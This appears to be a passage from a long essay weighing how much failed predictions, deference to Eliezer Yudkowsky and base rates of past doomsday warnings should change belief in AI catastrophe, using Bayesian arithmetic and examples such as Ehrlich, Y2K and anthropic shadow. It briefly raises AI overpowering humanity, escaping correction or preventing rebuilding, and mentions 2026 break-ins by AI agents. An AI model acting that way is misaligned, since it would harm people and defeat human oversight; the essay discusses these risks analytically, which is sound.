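It's a mistake to conclude that something is unlikely just because you've stopped trusting the adviser who warned about it. In Goldman's example, you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of the passing cars. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. If the speaker said the last car was red, you no longer have a reason to believe it, but you haven't learned that the car was some other colour.

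Suppose a reader gives some danger a 10% chance before hearing from a witness. The reader thinks the witness would sound the alarm 90% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. The alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the reader's odds from 1:9 to 1:1, or a 50% chance. If the reader then learns that the witness would have sounded the alarm either way, the ratio becomes 1 and the probability returns to 10%. It would fall below 10% only if the witness were more likely to sound the alarm when there is no danger than when there is.

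A low success rate doesn't necessarily justify betting against someone. Suppose a person predicts a major earthquake in a different town each week, and 30% of the predictions come true. People in the next town named should leave immediately, because major earthquakes hit any particular town so rarely that the predictions are very informative. A 30% success rate is worthless only if the predicted events happen about 30% of the time anyway.

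People who believed in AI risk only because Yudkowsky did should therefore return to whatever they would believe if they had never heard his opinion. This may differ from what they believed before they came across him, because he may also have taught them arguments they can judge for themselves, which his record doesn't weaken.

### The argument over deferring to Yudkowsky

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* led to a dispute in 2022 about how far people should trust someone who is both original and often wrong. Garfinkel wrote it after Yudkowsky published an essay suggesting that humanity was almost certain to die and could only hope to do so "with dignity". Garfinkel worried that newcomers to the subject were adopting this outlook largely because Yudkowsky held it. He thought that exaggerated fear could cause people to neglect other dangers, harm their well-being and make the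 movement look irrational. Garfinkel also noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask anyone to defer to him and has often warned against it.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that Yudkowsky's mixed record didn't support Garfinkel's conclusion. Ngo considers Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic, and argued that for people who break new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thinks others have cleaner records mostly because they never made big claims. Ngo also said that cautious people tend to state views that already account for other people's opinions, while Yudkowsky may be stating what his own arguments suggest to him. If people reward the cautious for sounding sensible, they end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring to others.

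Garfinkel replied that being an unusually innovative thinker doesn't make someone's probabilities unusually reliable. He said people no longer needed help deciding whether to take AI risk seriously, but they did need to know whether the risk was closer to 5% or 99%.

Ngo thought the exact number mattered less than having the right ideas. Rohin Shah answered that this may be true for people whose job is to come up with ideas, but not for people who have to make decisions. One of his examples was whether funders should move nearly all their money for preventing biological disasters to AI risk. If there is a 99.99% chance that AI kills everyone anyway, preventing a biological extinction matters in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, as Shah believes, it matters in more than half of cases. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure only second-hand, and Ngo thought some of the numbers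 Shah attributed to Yudkowsky were uncharitable.

In Shah's example, raising the estimated risk from 5% to 50% roughly halves the estimated value of the biological work, while raising it from 50% to 99.99% divides that value by 5,000. A funder who wrongly accepts near-certainty therefore undervalues the work far more than one who mistakes a serious risk for a likely one.

Ngo's alternative was to correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then still give his way of seeing the problem a lot of weight. He illustrated this with another of Shah's examples, an organisation devoted to solving Yudkowsky's health problems. Its value depends mainly on whether a few key claims behind Yudkowsky's research are right. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks they are 90% likely to be right, while Ngo and all other safety researchers think 10%. Someone who gives Yudkowsky no more weight than a typical researcher ends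 up at about 10%. Someone who halves Yudkowsky's figure for overconfidence, and then gives it 30% of the total weight, gets:

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The answer is about 0.2, twice 0.1. Ngo considered a factor of two small, given how uncertain the value of such projects is.

Shah found this a strange way to compare projects. By the same method, if one person is 70% sure that the supporters of a health charity are right and another is 50% sure, the charity's value to the two of them could differ only by a factor of 1.4. But people's estimates of how much good a project does can differ by a factor of thousands. Ngo then said he wanted people to work out what each outlook recommends and find a compromise between the recommendations, instead of averaging probabilities. Shah thought this was reasonable but that the weight given to each outlook would still matter a lot. Reducing an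 outlook's weight from 0.5 to 0.3, for example, would shift 20% of a funder's resources away from it.

Ngo's method can also show how far deference alone should take someone on the danger from AI, though his own sum did not estimate that danger. Suppose a reader gives the core claim a 10% probability and gives Yudkowsky's view 30% of the weight. If the reader accepts his near-100% uncorrected, the result is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37%. Halving his figure first gives 22%. Either result is a serious risk but not a near-certainty. Even with his figure uncorrected, the reader would have to give Yudkowsky about 89% of the weight to reach 90%, which is hard to justify for anyone with his record.

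Garfinkel later conceded publicly that his central claim could fairly be called "importantly under-supported", because he had listed reasons to trust Yudkowsky less without properly weighing them against reasons to trust him more. He also regretted not explaining how he had found his examples. A few years earlier, he had read through old papers and mailing lists and formed the impression that a dramatic, overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. He realised that he couldn't defend such a broad claim, but he still published the examples and described them as cherry-picked.

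He still thought the record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic predictions. He also thought pioneers deserve some extra trust, but less than people assume. For example, the first person to take seriously the theory that Covid leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it did. People can be early because they saw something others missed or because they were too confident before the evidence was in, and pioneers may become attached to their theories.

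Ngo and Garfinkel were partly answering different questions. Ngo makes a good case that a mixed record is no reason to stop reading someone who keeps finding important problems. But critics who cite failed predictions are usually attacking Yudkowsky's confidence, and even Ngo agreed that people should adjust Yudkowsky's numbers downwards.

### Many experts or one

Yudkowsky's record would matter much less if plenty of other experts had become worried for their own reasons rather than because he was. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once you know what the guru thinks, learning that a thousand followers agree gives you no new evidence, even though each follower is right exactly as often as the guru.

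Goldman shows that even if a follower adopts only 80% of the guru's opinions, their agreement still adds nothing if they are just as likely to adopt the false ones as the true ones. A second expert's agreement counts only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

In an invented example, five experts are worried, and one of them is the leader. A reader starts out thinking the core claim is 10% likely to be true. The leader is three times as likely to be worried if the claim is true as if it is false. The other four might have formed their opinions separately, with each as informative as the leader. They might have heard and examined the leader's reasons, so that each is one and a half times as likely to agree if the claim is true as if it is false. Or they might just be following the leader.

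| How the other four formed their views | Credence after hearing all five | Credence if the leader's opinion turns out to be worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 96% | 90% |
| By examining the leader's reasons | 63% | 36% |
| By following the leader | 25% | 10% |

Discrediting the leader barely changes the reader's estimate if the experts are independent, but returns it to 10% if they are followers. No real group of experts is as independent as the one in the first row, because people in the same field read the same papers and talk to each other.

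There is evidence of both independence and deference among people who worry about AI. Paul Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI will improve, so he is clearly not copying Yudkowsky's opinions. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, was publicly rather dismissive of AI risk before he changed his mind and analysed why he had been wrong. His agreement with Yudkowsky therefore probably depends on the evidence, which is what Goldman requires.

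But Garfinkel noticed that Yudkowsky's essay about dying with dignity caused a great stir although it contained no substantial new arguments. He doubted that the same essay by anyone else would have had nearly as much impact. This weakens one of Ngo's points. Ngo thought that the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over ten years, and that this was much better evidence about him than Garfinkel's examples. The shift is good evidence if the members examined his arguments and found them convincing, but not if they moved because he and the people around him were so sure.

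Outsiders will find it hard to tell which of these happened. *Ingroup Deference* suggests that people who have followed a community's thinking for years have an advantage, because they know how it came to hold its views. They may remember which objections people raised and whether anyone answered them. But they are also most likely to have absorbed those views from their friends.

Choosing better experts by their records doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Huang, in *Track Records*, built a computer model of a community of scientists trying to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin, interprets the results with more or less error, and can see exactly how accurate everyone's past predictions have been. In one version, the scientists rank each other but rely only on their own tosses. In the other, they also adjust their beliefs towards those of the scientists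 with the best records. Under plausible conditions, the second community ends up less accurate and worse at recognising the real experts, because its members settle too early on the opinions of a few people. If everyone who worries about AI deferred to whoever had the best forecasting record instead of to Yudkowsky, they would still all be exposed to one person's mistakes.

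## Do earlier failed warnings of disaster make this one less likely?

Someone who has never heard of Yudkowsky can still doubt warnings about AI, because people have predicted the end of the world for centuries and it hasn't happened. This is the broadest version of the track-record argument, since it relies only on how often warnings of this kind come true.

### Why people keep expecting the end

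Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies society and industry, makes the best case for the argument in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay in Palladium. He thinks that since the First World War the Western public has nearly always expected some technology to destroy civilisation. Between the wars, most people who feared this were worried about the trend towards deadlier weapons rather than any particular weapon. After 1945 they feared nuclear explosions, then lasting radiation, then a "nuclear winter" in which soot from burning cities blocks the sun. People also feared famine, exhausted mines, pollution and a planet too hot to live on. They give each apocalypse about twenty or thirty years to arrive and then lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted it.

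Landau-Taylor sees the same steps each time. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, which rests on much weaker assumptions. Activists and journalists spread that description and leave out the caveats. With AI, he points out, the idea that artificial minds might compete with people is at least as old as a 1920 play about robots. Today's warners added the claim that such minds are coming soon.

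In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026), who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, compares people who warn about AI to religious groups that took the troubles of their time as signs of a coming apocalypse. He thinks the new element is computing, because charts and simulations give these groups' modern successors an air of objectivity. His main precedent is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that used a computer model to predict environmental collapse.

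Both writers offer a reason why warnings would appear whether or not there was danger, which makes their argument much better than a list of old scares. But a warning that would have appeared either way is not evidence for or against danger, so what people believe should still depend on the arguments about AI. Landau-Taylor more or less agrees. He allows that the failure of the vivid pictures "may have little bearing on the abstract case for doom" and recommends judging each prediction on its technical merits. His essay mainly gives a reason to doubt that catastrophe is coming soon.

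Recht also responds to people who cite successful forecasts of AI progress. He calls scenarios like *AI 2027* "design documents" because they describe what AI companies want to build and are spending trillions of dollars on. That is a good reason to give the forecasters less credit for foresight, but not to feel safer, because the companies' efforts make very powerful AI more likely to arrive. Recht himself says the companies' desires should scare us.

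### Ten failures or a hundred

Laplace, the mathematician who calculated the moon's motion, also devised a rule for estimating how likely something is from how often it has happened:

chance that the next warning comes true = (warnings that came true + 1) ÷ (all warnings so far + 2)

If ten earlier warnings all failed, the next has a 1 in 12 chance of coming true, or about 8%. If a hundred all failed, the chance is 1 in 102, or about 1%. An 8% chance of catastrophe would still be a serious risk, so it matters a lot whether we count ten earlier warnings or a hundred.

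These figures are only an illustration, because the rule depends on assumptions that don't fit warnings of disaster very well. It treats every possible success rate as equally likely at the start, so it would have given the first warning ever made a 50% chance of being right. Someone who started at 10% instead, and was equally ready to revise that estimate, would be at 1.7% after ten failures and 0.2% after a hundred.

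The rule also assumes that every warning has the same chance of coming true. *Memetic Judo #1*, a post on arguments against AI risk, objects that the most destructive technology people have keeps getting more destructive. An explosion in a TNT factory can flatten a city block, while a nuclear arsenal could flatten many cities. If the danger is growing, old failures are a weaker guide to new warnings. Landau-Taylor accepts that technology is becoming more destructive, but says the trend can't be used to predict whether the end will come in five years or five hundred.

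Finally, the cases should be independent of each other. Landau-Taylor notes that Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who predicted mass famine in the 1970s, was also one of the chief organisers of the nuclear winter campaign. Those two warnings therefore aren't fully independent.

The person making the argument chooses which earlier warnings belong in the reference class, since nobody has the authority to settle it. The class "prophecies of the end of the world" has hundreds of members and implies that the next prophecy has hardly any chance of coming true. "Dangers from new technology that worried the people building it" is a much smaller class, and some of those dangers were real. Probability theory has no rule for choosing between the two. A sensible test is whether the earlier warnings failed for a reason that might also apply to AI.

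### What the old warnings said

Applying that test means looking at who shared each fear, and at whether the main claim failed or only the details.

| Warning | Did specialists share the fear? | What happened to the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Trains and electricity, 19th century | Some feared local harm | Nobody of note had predicted the end of the world |
| The Millerites, 1844 | No | It failed |
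| Bombers, 1932 | Some air force officers did | Cities burned, but civilisation survived |
| Famine in the 1970s | They were divided | It failed |
| The Y2K computer bug, 2000 | Yes | The bug was real, and engineers fixed most of it in time |
| The Large Hadron Collider, 2008 | Hardly any did | It failed |
| Global warming, from 1970 | Yes | The planet warmed roughly as projected |

Sarah Guo's examples, trains and electricity, don't belong in a class of failed doomsday warnings. Some Victorian doctors thought that the speed and jolting of trains drove passengers mad. New Yorkers reasonably demanded that electricity companies bury their overhead wires after a series of fatal accidents. Landau-Taylor had every reason to include an apocalyptic panic from this period but finds none. The nearest thing was a worry that coal would run out and industry would collapse, and the public took almost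 no notice of it.

The Millerites did predict the end of the world. William Miller, an American preacher, calculated from the Bible that Christ would return in about 1843, and his followers eventually settled on 22 October 1844. When the day passed, some of them decided that the date was right but the event had taken place in heaven, which clearly fails Lakatos's test. The episode shows that a group of sincere people can be very sure of a date and still be wrong. But their prediction came from reading scripture, so its failure is very weak evidence about a prediction that comes from studying machines.

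The fear of bombers is a much closer match. In 1932, the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air power. In the Second World War, bombers burned London, Dresden and Tokyo. But within about a decade, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki all had more people than before the war. Baldwin foresaw how destructive bombers would be but underestimated how much damage a society can survive. People who think AI could destroy humanity may be making the same mistake, although an AI, unlike a bomber, might act to stop people from rebuilding.

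Landau-Taylor's list also includes nuclear winter, but that is a prediction about what would follow a large nuclear war, and there hasn't been one. His better evidence against it is that smoke from burning oil wells in the 1991 Gulf War didn't rise as high as predicted, and that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the upper atmosphere faster than the models implied.

### Ehrlich's famines and the bet on metals

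Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. It was wrong about the main claim as well as the date, because food became more plentiful while the population grew.

Ehrlich is equally famous for losing a bet with the economist Julian Simon, who believed that human ingenuity would overcome shortages. Simon offered to bet that any resource Ehrlich chose would get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and worked out how much of each metal $200 would buy in 1980. The bet ran from September 1980 to September 1990, with prices adjusted for inflation (Marketplace, 2025). All five metals got cheaper, and Ehrlich owed Simon $576.07, according to Donella Meadows, lead author of *The Limits to Growth*.

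Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a second round of bets on different trends, with $1,000 on each. Econlib (2008) reproduces the list. They predicted, for example, that 2002 to 2004 would be warmer than 1992 to 1994, and that the air would contain more carbon dioxide in 2004 than in 1994. Simon declined, but Ehrlich would have won both of those bets.

Simon won his bet with Ehrlich over the prices of five metals partly by luck. Hannah Ritchie, a data researcher, checked the same metals decade by decade, and Econlib reports that Ehrlich would have won in some decades and Simon in others. Overall, prices hardly changed from 1900 to 2022. That is still evidence against Ehrlich's view, because prices should have risen if the world were running out of metals.

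The bet is poor evidence about the famine prediction, because metal prices could have risen without anyone starving. The failed famine prediction is the more useful precedent. Ehrlich assumed that a rising trend would continue and underestimated how people would respond to it. Someone who expects AI to grow more powerful while engineers fail to make it safer could be making the same mistake. If so, this weakens the fourth premise of the case for AI risk, that AI could succeed before people corrected it.

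### Physicists, climate scientists and their critics

In 2008, a man in Hawaii with a minor in physics sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the earth. CERN, the laboratory that built the machine, published a safety study, and leading physicists agreed that there was nothing to worry about. By contrast, many of the people who worry about AI are specialists, including Geoffrey Hinton. Specialists can be wrong, as some of Baldwin's air force officers were, but we can't learn from the collider case how often they are.

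Climate science is the best example of specialists whose warnings anyone can now check. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature with what happened between the year each was published and 2017 or the projection's end. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four predicted too much, and three predicted too little.

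A projection of this kind combines a theory of how the climate responds to greenhouse gases with a guess about future emissions, so it can get the warming wrong even if the physics is right. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared projected and observed warming for a given change in greenhouse gases and other human influences. On that measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The best-known case is a 1988 projection by James Hansen's team at NASA. Its middle scenario predicted too much warming, mostly because it assumed a stronger push from greenhouse gases than the climate received.

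The score is slightly less impressive than it looks, because three of the 17 projections are scenarios from that same 1988 paper, and "consistent" means only that the difference from observations was within the margin of error. But critics and defenders of AI warnings would both need a similar method. The climate scientists had written down their assumptions about emissions separately from their physics, so others could later find out which had failed.

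They succeeded in predicting warming. Activists who said that cities would be under water by 2015, or that the whole planet would become uninhabitable, were making different claims, and Landau-Taylor is right that the prediction about cities failed. Critics can therefore list climate change as a false alarm, and defenders can list it as a good forecast, by choosing whose predictions to count.

If we keep only warnings that had some informed support, threatened civilisation as a whole, and were put to the test without anyone having removed the danger, two remain in the table, those about bombers and famine. Laplace's rule then gives the next warning a 1 in 4 chance of coming true. That number comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption of 50%, because two cases are too few to change it much. Including more kinds of warnings would add cases, but they would be less like the warning about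 AI.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have read the year 2000 as 1900. They worked for more than a decade to correct this, and governments spent billions. The United Nations set up a centre to track each country's progress, and Russia and the United States worked together to prevent a glitch from setting off a nuclear launch. When very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that there had never been a problem.

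Suppose a danger, if real, would cause a disaster 90% of the time when people ignore it but only 10% of the time when they prepare. If they ignore it and nothing happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.1, and someone who was 50% sure the danger was real should lower their estimate to 9%. If they prepare and nothing happens, the ratio is 0.9, and the estimate should fall only to 47%. A warning that people acted on should therefore count less as a failed prediction than one they ignored.

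Anyone whose prediction fails can claim to have prevented the disaster, so the claim needs separate evidence. There was some for Y2K, because an engineer could set a computer's clock to the last minute of 1999, wait, and see what broke. Critics reply that countries that did little to prepare also avoided serious trouble. Those countries may have been using software that Western companies had already repaired, or had fewer computers to go wrong. Settling how much of the spending was necessary would require figures for individual countries.

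In a section he wrote for *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo says he thinks most doomsday warnings with strong expert support were about real dangers that people averted or partly averted. Of his four examples, he puts the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war in this group, and counts the fear that population would outgrow the food supply as false. He concludes that we should assume by default that the risk from AI is real too. That conclusion is too strong, because he made the list from memory, as he admits, and it isn't clear that ozone loss or climate change would have killed everyone even if people had done nothing.

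Most of the failed predictions by people who warn about AI also can't be excused by saying that the warnings prevented the disaster. The prediction that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010 failed because the technology never came close to existing, not because a treaty or safety programme stopped it. By the end of 1999, governments were confident about Y2K because engineers knew how to fix it, whereas AI researchers have no agreed method for making sure that AI smarter than people does what its makers intend.

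### Picked examples on both sides

A blogger who takes AI risk seriously was baffled by a popular thread that argued, in effect, that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out fine, and so AI will be fine. The blogger compared this to arguing that because somebody once wrongly said halibut isn't a fish, AI must be a fish. Everyone already knew that some fears are groundless, so one more example shouldn't change anyone's mind.

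The best defence the blogger could find for such examples is that they remind people of a general pattern of worrying too much. But people have also worried too little, as with tobacco and lead in petrol. To use the first pattern as evidence, critics would have to show that it is more common than the second, and nobody has counted. The coffee example doesn't show that superhuman AI is safe, but the blogger admits that his own side argues in the same way. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one, which doesn't show that superhuman AI is possible.

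This is a good reply to people who cite a single scare, but it doesn't refute Landau-Taylor's argument, which offers a series of cases and an explanation for them. The comparison with tobacco also confuses two questions. Tobacco shows that people sometimes overlook real dangers. Critics of AI warnings are asking what share of warnings come true, and a danger that nobody warned about doesn't affect that share.

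Some defenders go further and claim the old warnings were correct. In *The doomers were right* (October 2025), algon33 argued that books did weaken people's ability to recite epic poems, that machines did put textile workers out of work, and that coffee houses did breed revolutions. Few people today regret most of these changes, but those who warned of them would have.

Readers answered with examples of warnings that failed. Predictions of the Rapture have failed dozens of times, and Dungeons & Dragons didn't turn its players into satanists. One reader said that picking cases on either side is a very poor way to judge a new warning. Sceptics claim that people are biased towards expecting the worst. Refuting that would take a collection of warnings not chosen for their outcomes, and none seems to exist. Another reader thought the essay used the wrong kind of warning, because it was about moral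 and social decline, whereas AI risk is about everyone dying. This reader suggested that anyone in medieval China who said the Mongols would destroy their society had given a warning of the second kind that came true.

### Who is left to count the failures

Anyone who looks through a record of extinction warnings will find that all of them failed, because if one had come true, nobody would be left to look. *Memetic Judo #1* gives this as a reason to distrust the record.

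The point doesn't apply to most of the cases above. If Ehrlich's famines or Baldwin's war had brought down civilisation, some people would still have been alive to write about it. But the point raises a difficult question about evidence when the predicted disaster is extinction.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, give the example of a supervolcano that has a 50% chance of erupting in some long period, where people have only a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. The chance that it erupts and people survive is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%, and the chance that it doesn't erupt is 50%. Survivors would therefore find an eruption in their past in only 5 out of 55 cases, or 9%. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high.

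The gap grows as the event becomes deadlier. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates from history. They write mainly about natural dangers such as asteroids, but they also criticise the Large Hadron Collider's safety study, which relied partly on the solar system having lasted so long. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the region of history that nobody could have lived to see.

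The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but thinks it leaves out the evidence that people survived at all. In the example, people have a 55% chance of surviving each period, so their chance of surviving twenty periods is 0.55²⁰, or about 1 in 156,000. People who find that they have lasted that long should strongly doubt that eruptions are so common. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out, so over a long enough history the number of recorded eruptions is a fair guide to the danger.

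He explains the mistake with a fishing net. Sarah's net has six-inch holes, so she catches only fish longer than six inches. If she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no smaller fish, even though she couldn't have caught one. Likewise, our survival is evidence about fatal disasters, even though we couldn't have observed the opposite.

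To test this, Thomas imagines a Martian called Jill who studies the earth's history from a safe distance. She could have seen humanity die out, so she can clearly learn something from its survival. But a person on earth has the same facts about eruptions, and Thomas sees no reason why the two should draw different conclusions.

*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, a forum post, applies similar reasoning to the Cold War. Suppose the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of ending in extinction, and both seemed equally likely beforehand. People had a 1% chance of surviving in the first case and 90% in the second, so their survival makes the lower risk 90 times as likely as the higher one. The post gets the same answer under two rival theories of how to reason from one's own existence. Some philosophers may still disagree, since Thomas says his full analysis depends on choices that are contentious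 in this field.

If Thomas is right, critics can fairly count failed extinction warnings as evidence. But his reasoning applies to repeated events with a constant chance, like tosses of the same coin. People who survive many periods near a volcano learn about the risk from that volcano. Surviving the Cold War is evidence about nuclear weapons and the governments that held them, but much weaker evidence about machines more capable than any government, which nobody has built yet.

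### What a base rate can set

A base rate can give people a starting point before they look at the case for AI risk. How much evidence they then need depends on which class they chose. This table shows the likelihood ratio that would take them from each starting point to each strength of the core claim:

| Starting point | To reach 10% (a serious risk) | To reach 60% (likely) | To reach 99% (near-certain) |
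|---|---|---|---|
| About 8%, after ten failures | 1.2 | 17 | 1,100 |
| About 1%, after a hundred failures | 11 | 150 | 10,000 |

A base rate can also show how much weight to give to being convinced by a warning. Many intelligent people found *The Population Bomb* persuasive. If careful readers find 10% of false alarms persuasive, then being persuaded can multiply the odds that a danger is real by at most 10, even if they find every warning of a real danger persuasive. Someone who starts at 8% could reach just under 50%, while someone who starts at 1% could reach only 9%. To be nearly certain, either person would need evidence that false alarms almost never produce, such as the tests in which engineers set computer clocks forward to check for Y2K failures.

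The record of failed warnings can't replace evidence about AI itself. We can't learn from the failed predictions of Miller, Baldwin and Ehrlich whether training gives an AI the goals its makers intended, or whether people could switch it off in time. A critic who lists them again gives no new evidence to a reader who already had them in mind.

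## Does it count against the warning that no catastrophe has happened yet?

Critics can argue from the AI warning's own record, without citing older scares. People have warned about AI catastrophe for more than twenty years, and AI hasn't killed everyone or taken control. How much this counts against the core claim depends on how likely a catastrophe was supposed to be by now.

Suppose someone has a 20% credence that AI will cause the catastrophe and thinks that, if it does, the catastrophe is equally likely to happen in any of the next 40 years. The chance that the first four years pass without it is then 90% if AI will cause it and 100% if AI won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9, so after those four years the credence falls from 20% to about 18%. If the same person had instead thought that 80% of the chance fell in those four years, the ratio would be 0.2 and the credence would fall to about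 5%.

The danger might also start small and grow as AI improves. The middle column of this table assumes it grows steadily, so the tenth year is ten times as dangerous as the first. The last column spreads the remaining 20% of the chance evenly over the later years.

| Quiet years so far | Danger spread evenly over 40 years | Danger growing every year | 80% of the danger in the first four years |
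|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 18% | 20% | 5% |
| 20 | 11% | 16% | 3% |
| 36 | 2% | 4% | 0.6% |

Someone who expects the danger to grow should lose almost no confidence in the warning during the first years without a catastrophe, but should lose more as those years add up. If they still believe the warning as strongly after 36 such years, they have not lowered their confidence as their own forecast requires.

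Confidence in the core claim can fall without the next few years becoming any safer. If the 20% risk is spread evenly, the chance of catastrophe in the first four years is 2%, a tenth of the total. After four quiet years, the chance for the next four is still about 2%, because the remaining risk is spread over fewer years. For the person who expected most of the risk early, the chance drops from 16% in the first four years to about 0.5% in the next four.

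Most people who warn about AI expect a catastrophe only once AI is more capable than people at nearly everything that brings power. No such AI exists yet, so on their view a catastrophe before now was very unlikely. The lack of one counts more against the view of Yudkowsky, who thinks AI could overpower humanity at almost any point. But he hasn't given any dates, so readers have to guess how much of the danger he expected before now.

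### Confident and cautious warnings

Suppose someone warns of twenty separate dangers, giving each a 5% chance of causing disaster. The chance that none of them does is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so that outcome would not be surprising. If the person had said 50% for each, the chance of no disasters would be about one in a million.

Lowering a credence from 20% to 1% takes a likelihood ratio of about 1/25. If the alternative is that there was no danger at all, five warnings that each gave a 50% chance of catastrophe are enough when none follows, compared with 63 warnings at 5% or 159 at 2%. Low-probability warnings still add up, and twenty at 5% with no catastrophe would lower a reader's credence from 20% to 8%. But if twenty people give the same 5% warning about the same year, a year without catastrophe counts only once, and the ratio is only 0.95.

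Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade is a cautious warning in this sense. If he meant a little over 10% and the decade passes without extinction, the ratio will be about 0.9. In a forum discussion, someone who puts the chance of doom at about 90% predicted that survivors would accuse them of crying wolf, and said that outcomes with a one-in-ten chance aren't that uncommon. They are right about such outcomes, but survival would still be strong evidence against the 90% estimate. Someone who started out giving equal weight to that estimate and a sceptic's 1% should give the 90% estimate only about 9% of the weight after survival.

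Calling for a precaution implies that a disaster is likely enough to justify it, not that the disaster will happen. If a safety test costs a thousandth as much as the disaster it would prevent, anyone who puts the chance of that disaster above 0.1% has a reason to want the test. Stopping all AI development would cost far more, so demanding it usually implies a higher probability, though even a small chance of extinction may justify a large cost. Critics can ask what probability would make a demand reasonable and hold the person making it to that figure.

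### A danger that grows with each step

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* that a warning can be wrong several times in a row and still be good advice. In his example, a doctor tells a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug, because nobody knows whether it's safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against 250 mg, and later 500 mg, and the patient takes both doses and is fine. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

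He gives numbers for a similar dispute about the war in Ukraine. Some people feared that Vladimir Putin would respond to new American weapons with a nuclear attack, and others took each delivery without an attack as proof that those fears were wrong. Suppose that under one theory each new type of weapon carries a 2% chance of a nuclear attack, under another it carries none, and each theory starts with a 50% probability of being true. After three deliveries without an attack, the probability of the first theory has fallen only to 48.5%.

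Alexander admits he made the mistake himself. Joe Biden's opponents called him demented in 2020 and 2022, and each time a good performance seemed to prove them wrong, so Alexander dismissed the same charge in 2024. He puts the chance of an old man becoming demented at about 4% a year, so if he hadn't paid attention for two years, there was an 8% chance that the charge had become true since.

Alexander sees the same reasoning in the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for AI models slightly larger than any that existed. Opponents said that safety advocates had also worried about smaller models, and that those had turned out to be harmless. He thinks this is like the patient pointing to the 500 mg dose.

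The argument works only if there is a reason to think that the danger grows with each step. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary woman called Penny Panic, who warns before every election that the Republicans will rule as dictators if they win. They keep winning, and it never happens. Nothing makes a dictatorship more likely with each win, so each failed prediction is a reason to trust her less. Suppose you started by giving equal weight to her estimate of 90% and your own of 0.00001%, which put the chance at 45%. After three Republican wins without a dictatorship, you should put it at 0.09%.

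Alexander says it would be surprising if AI in 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists. That is a good reason to expect AI to become more powerful, which is the first premise of the case for AI risk. It's a weaker reason to expect AI to have goals that nobody intended or to escape correction. Any substance is toxic at a high enough dose, but the risk at each step of AI progress could shrink, because engineers might get better at training AI as it becomes more powerful. So Alexander gives a good reason not to be reassured by the early steps, but people still need other arguments to believe the core claim.

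His example also leaves out the milder symptoms that many drugs cause before the dose becomes lethal. Doctors would look for these, and a patient who feels perfectly well after 500 mg has more reason for optimism than one who is vomiting. If the danger from AI grows with its abilities, smaller troubles should come first, and a long run of increasingly capable systems without any would be real evidence against the core claim. But the record so far includes the 2026 break-ins by AI agents.

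### Experts who say that only the timing was off

Philip Tetlock's research gives a reason to be wary of people who repeat a failed warning. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from specialists in world politics and studied how they reacted when they were wrong. A summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, lists three of their excuses: the timing was off, the event nearly happened, or they were unlucky.

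Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", experts who explain events with one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many. When their forecasts failed, hedgehogs changed their minds by only 19% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, and foxes by 59%. In the example where a credence should fall from 20% to about 5%, a typical fox would stop at about 11% and a typical hedgehog at about 17%.

In an interview for WNYC's *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock said that hedgehogs typically belong to political or theoretical movements, whose supporters help them come up with excuses. One is that the predicted event will still happen soon. Another is that overestimating a country's weapons was "the right mistake to have made", because underestimating them would have been worse.

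People who warn about AI make much the same defence when they say they were only being careful. The defence is fair if they spoke of a small chance at the time, as Alexander's doctor did, but not if they said disaster was nearly certain and later described the warning as a precaution.

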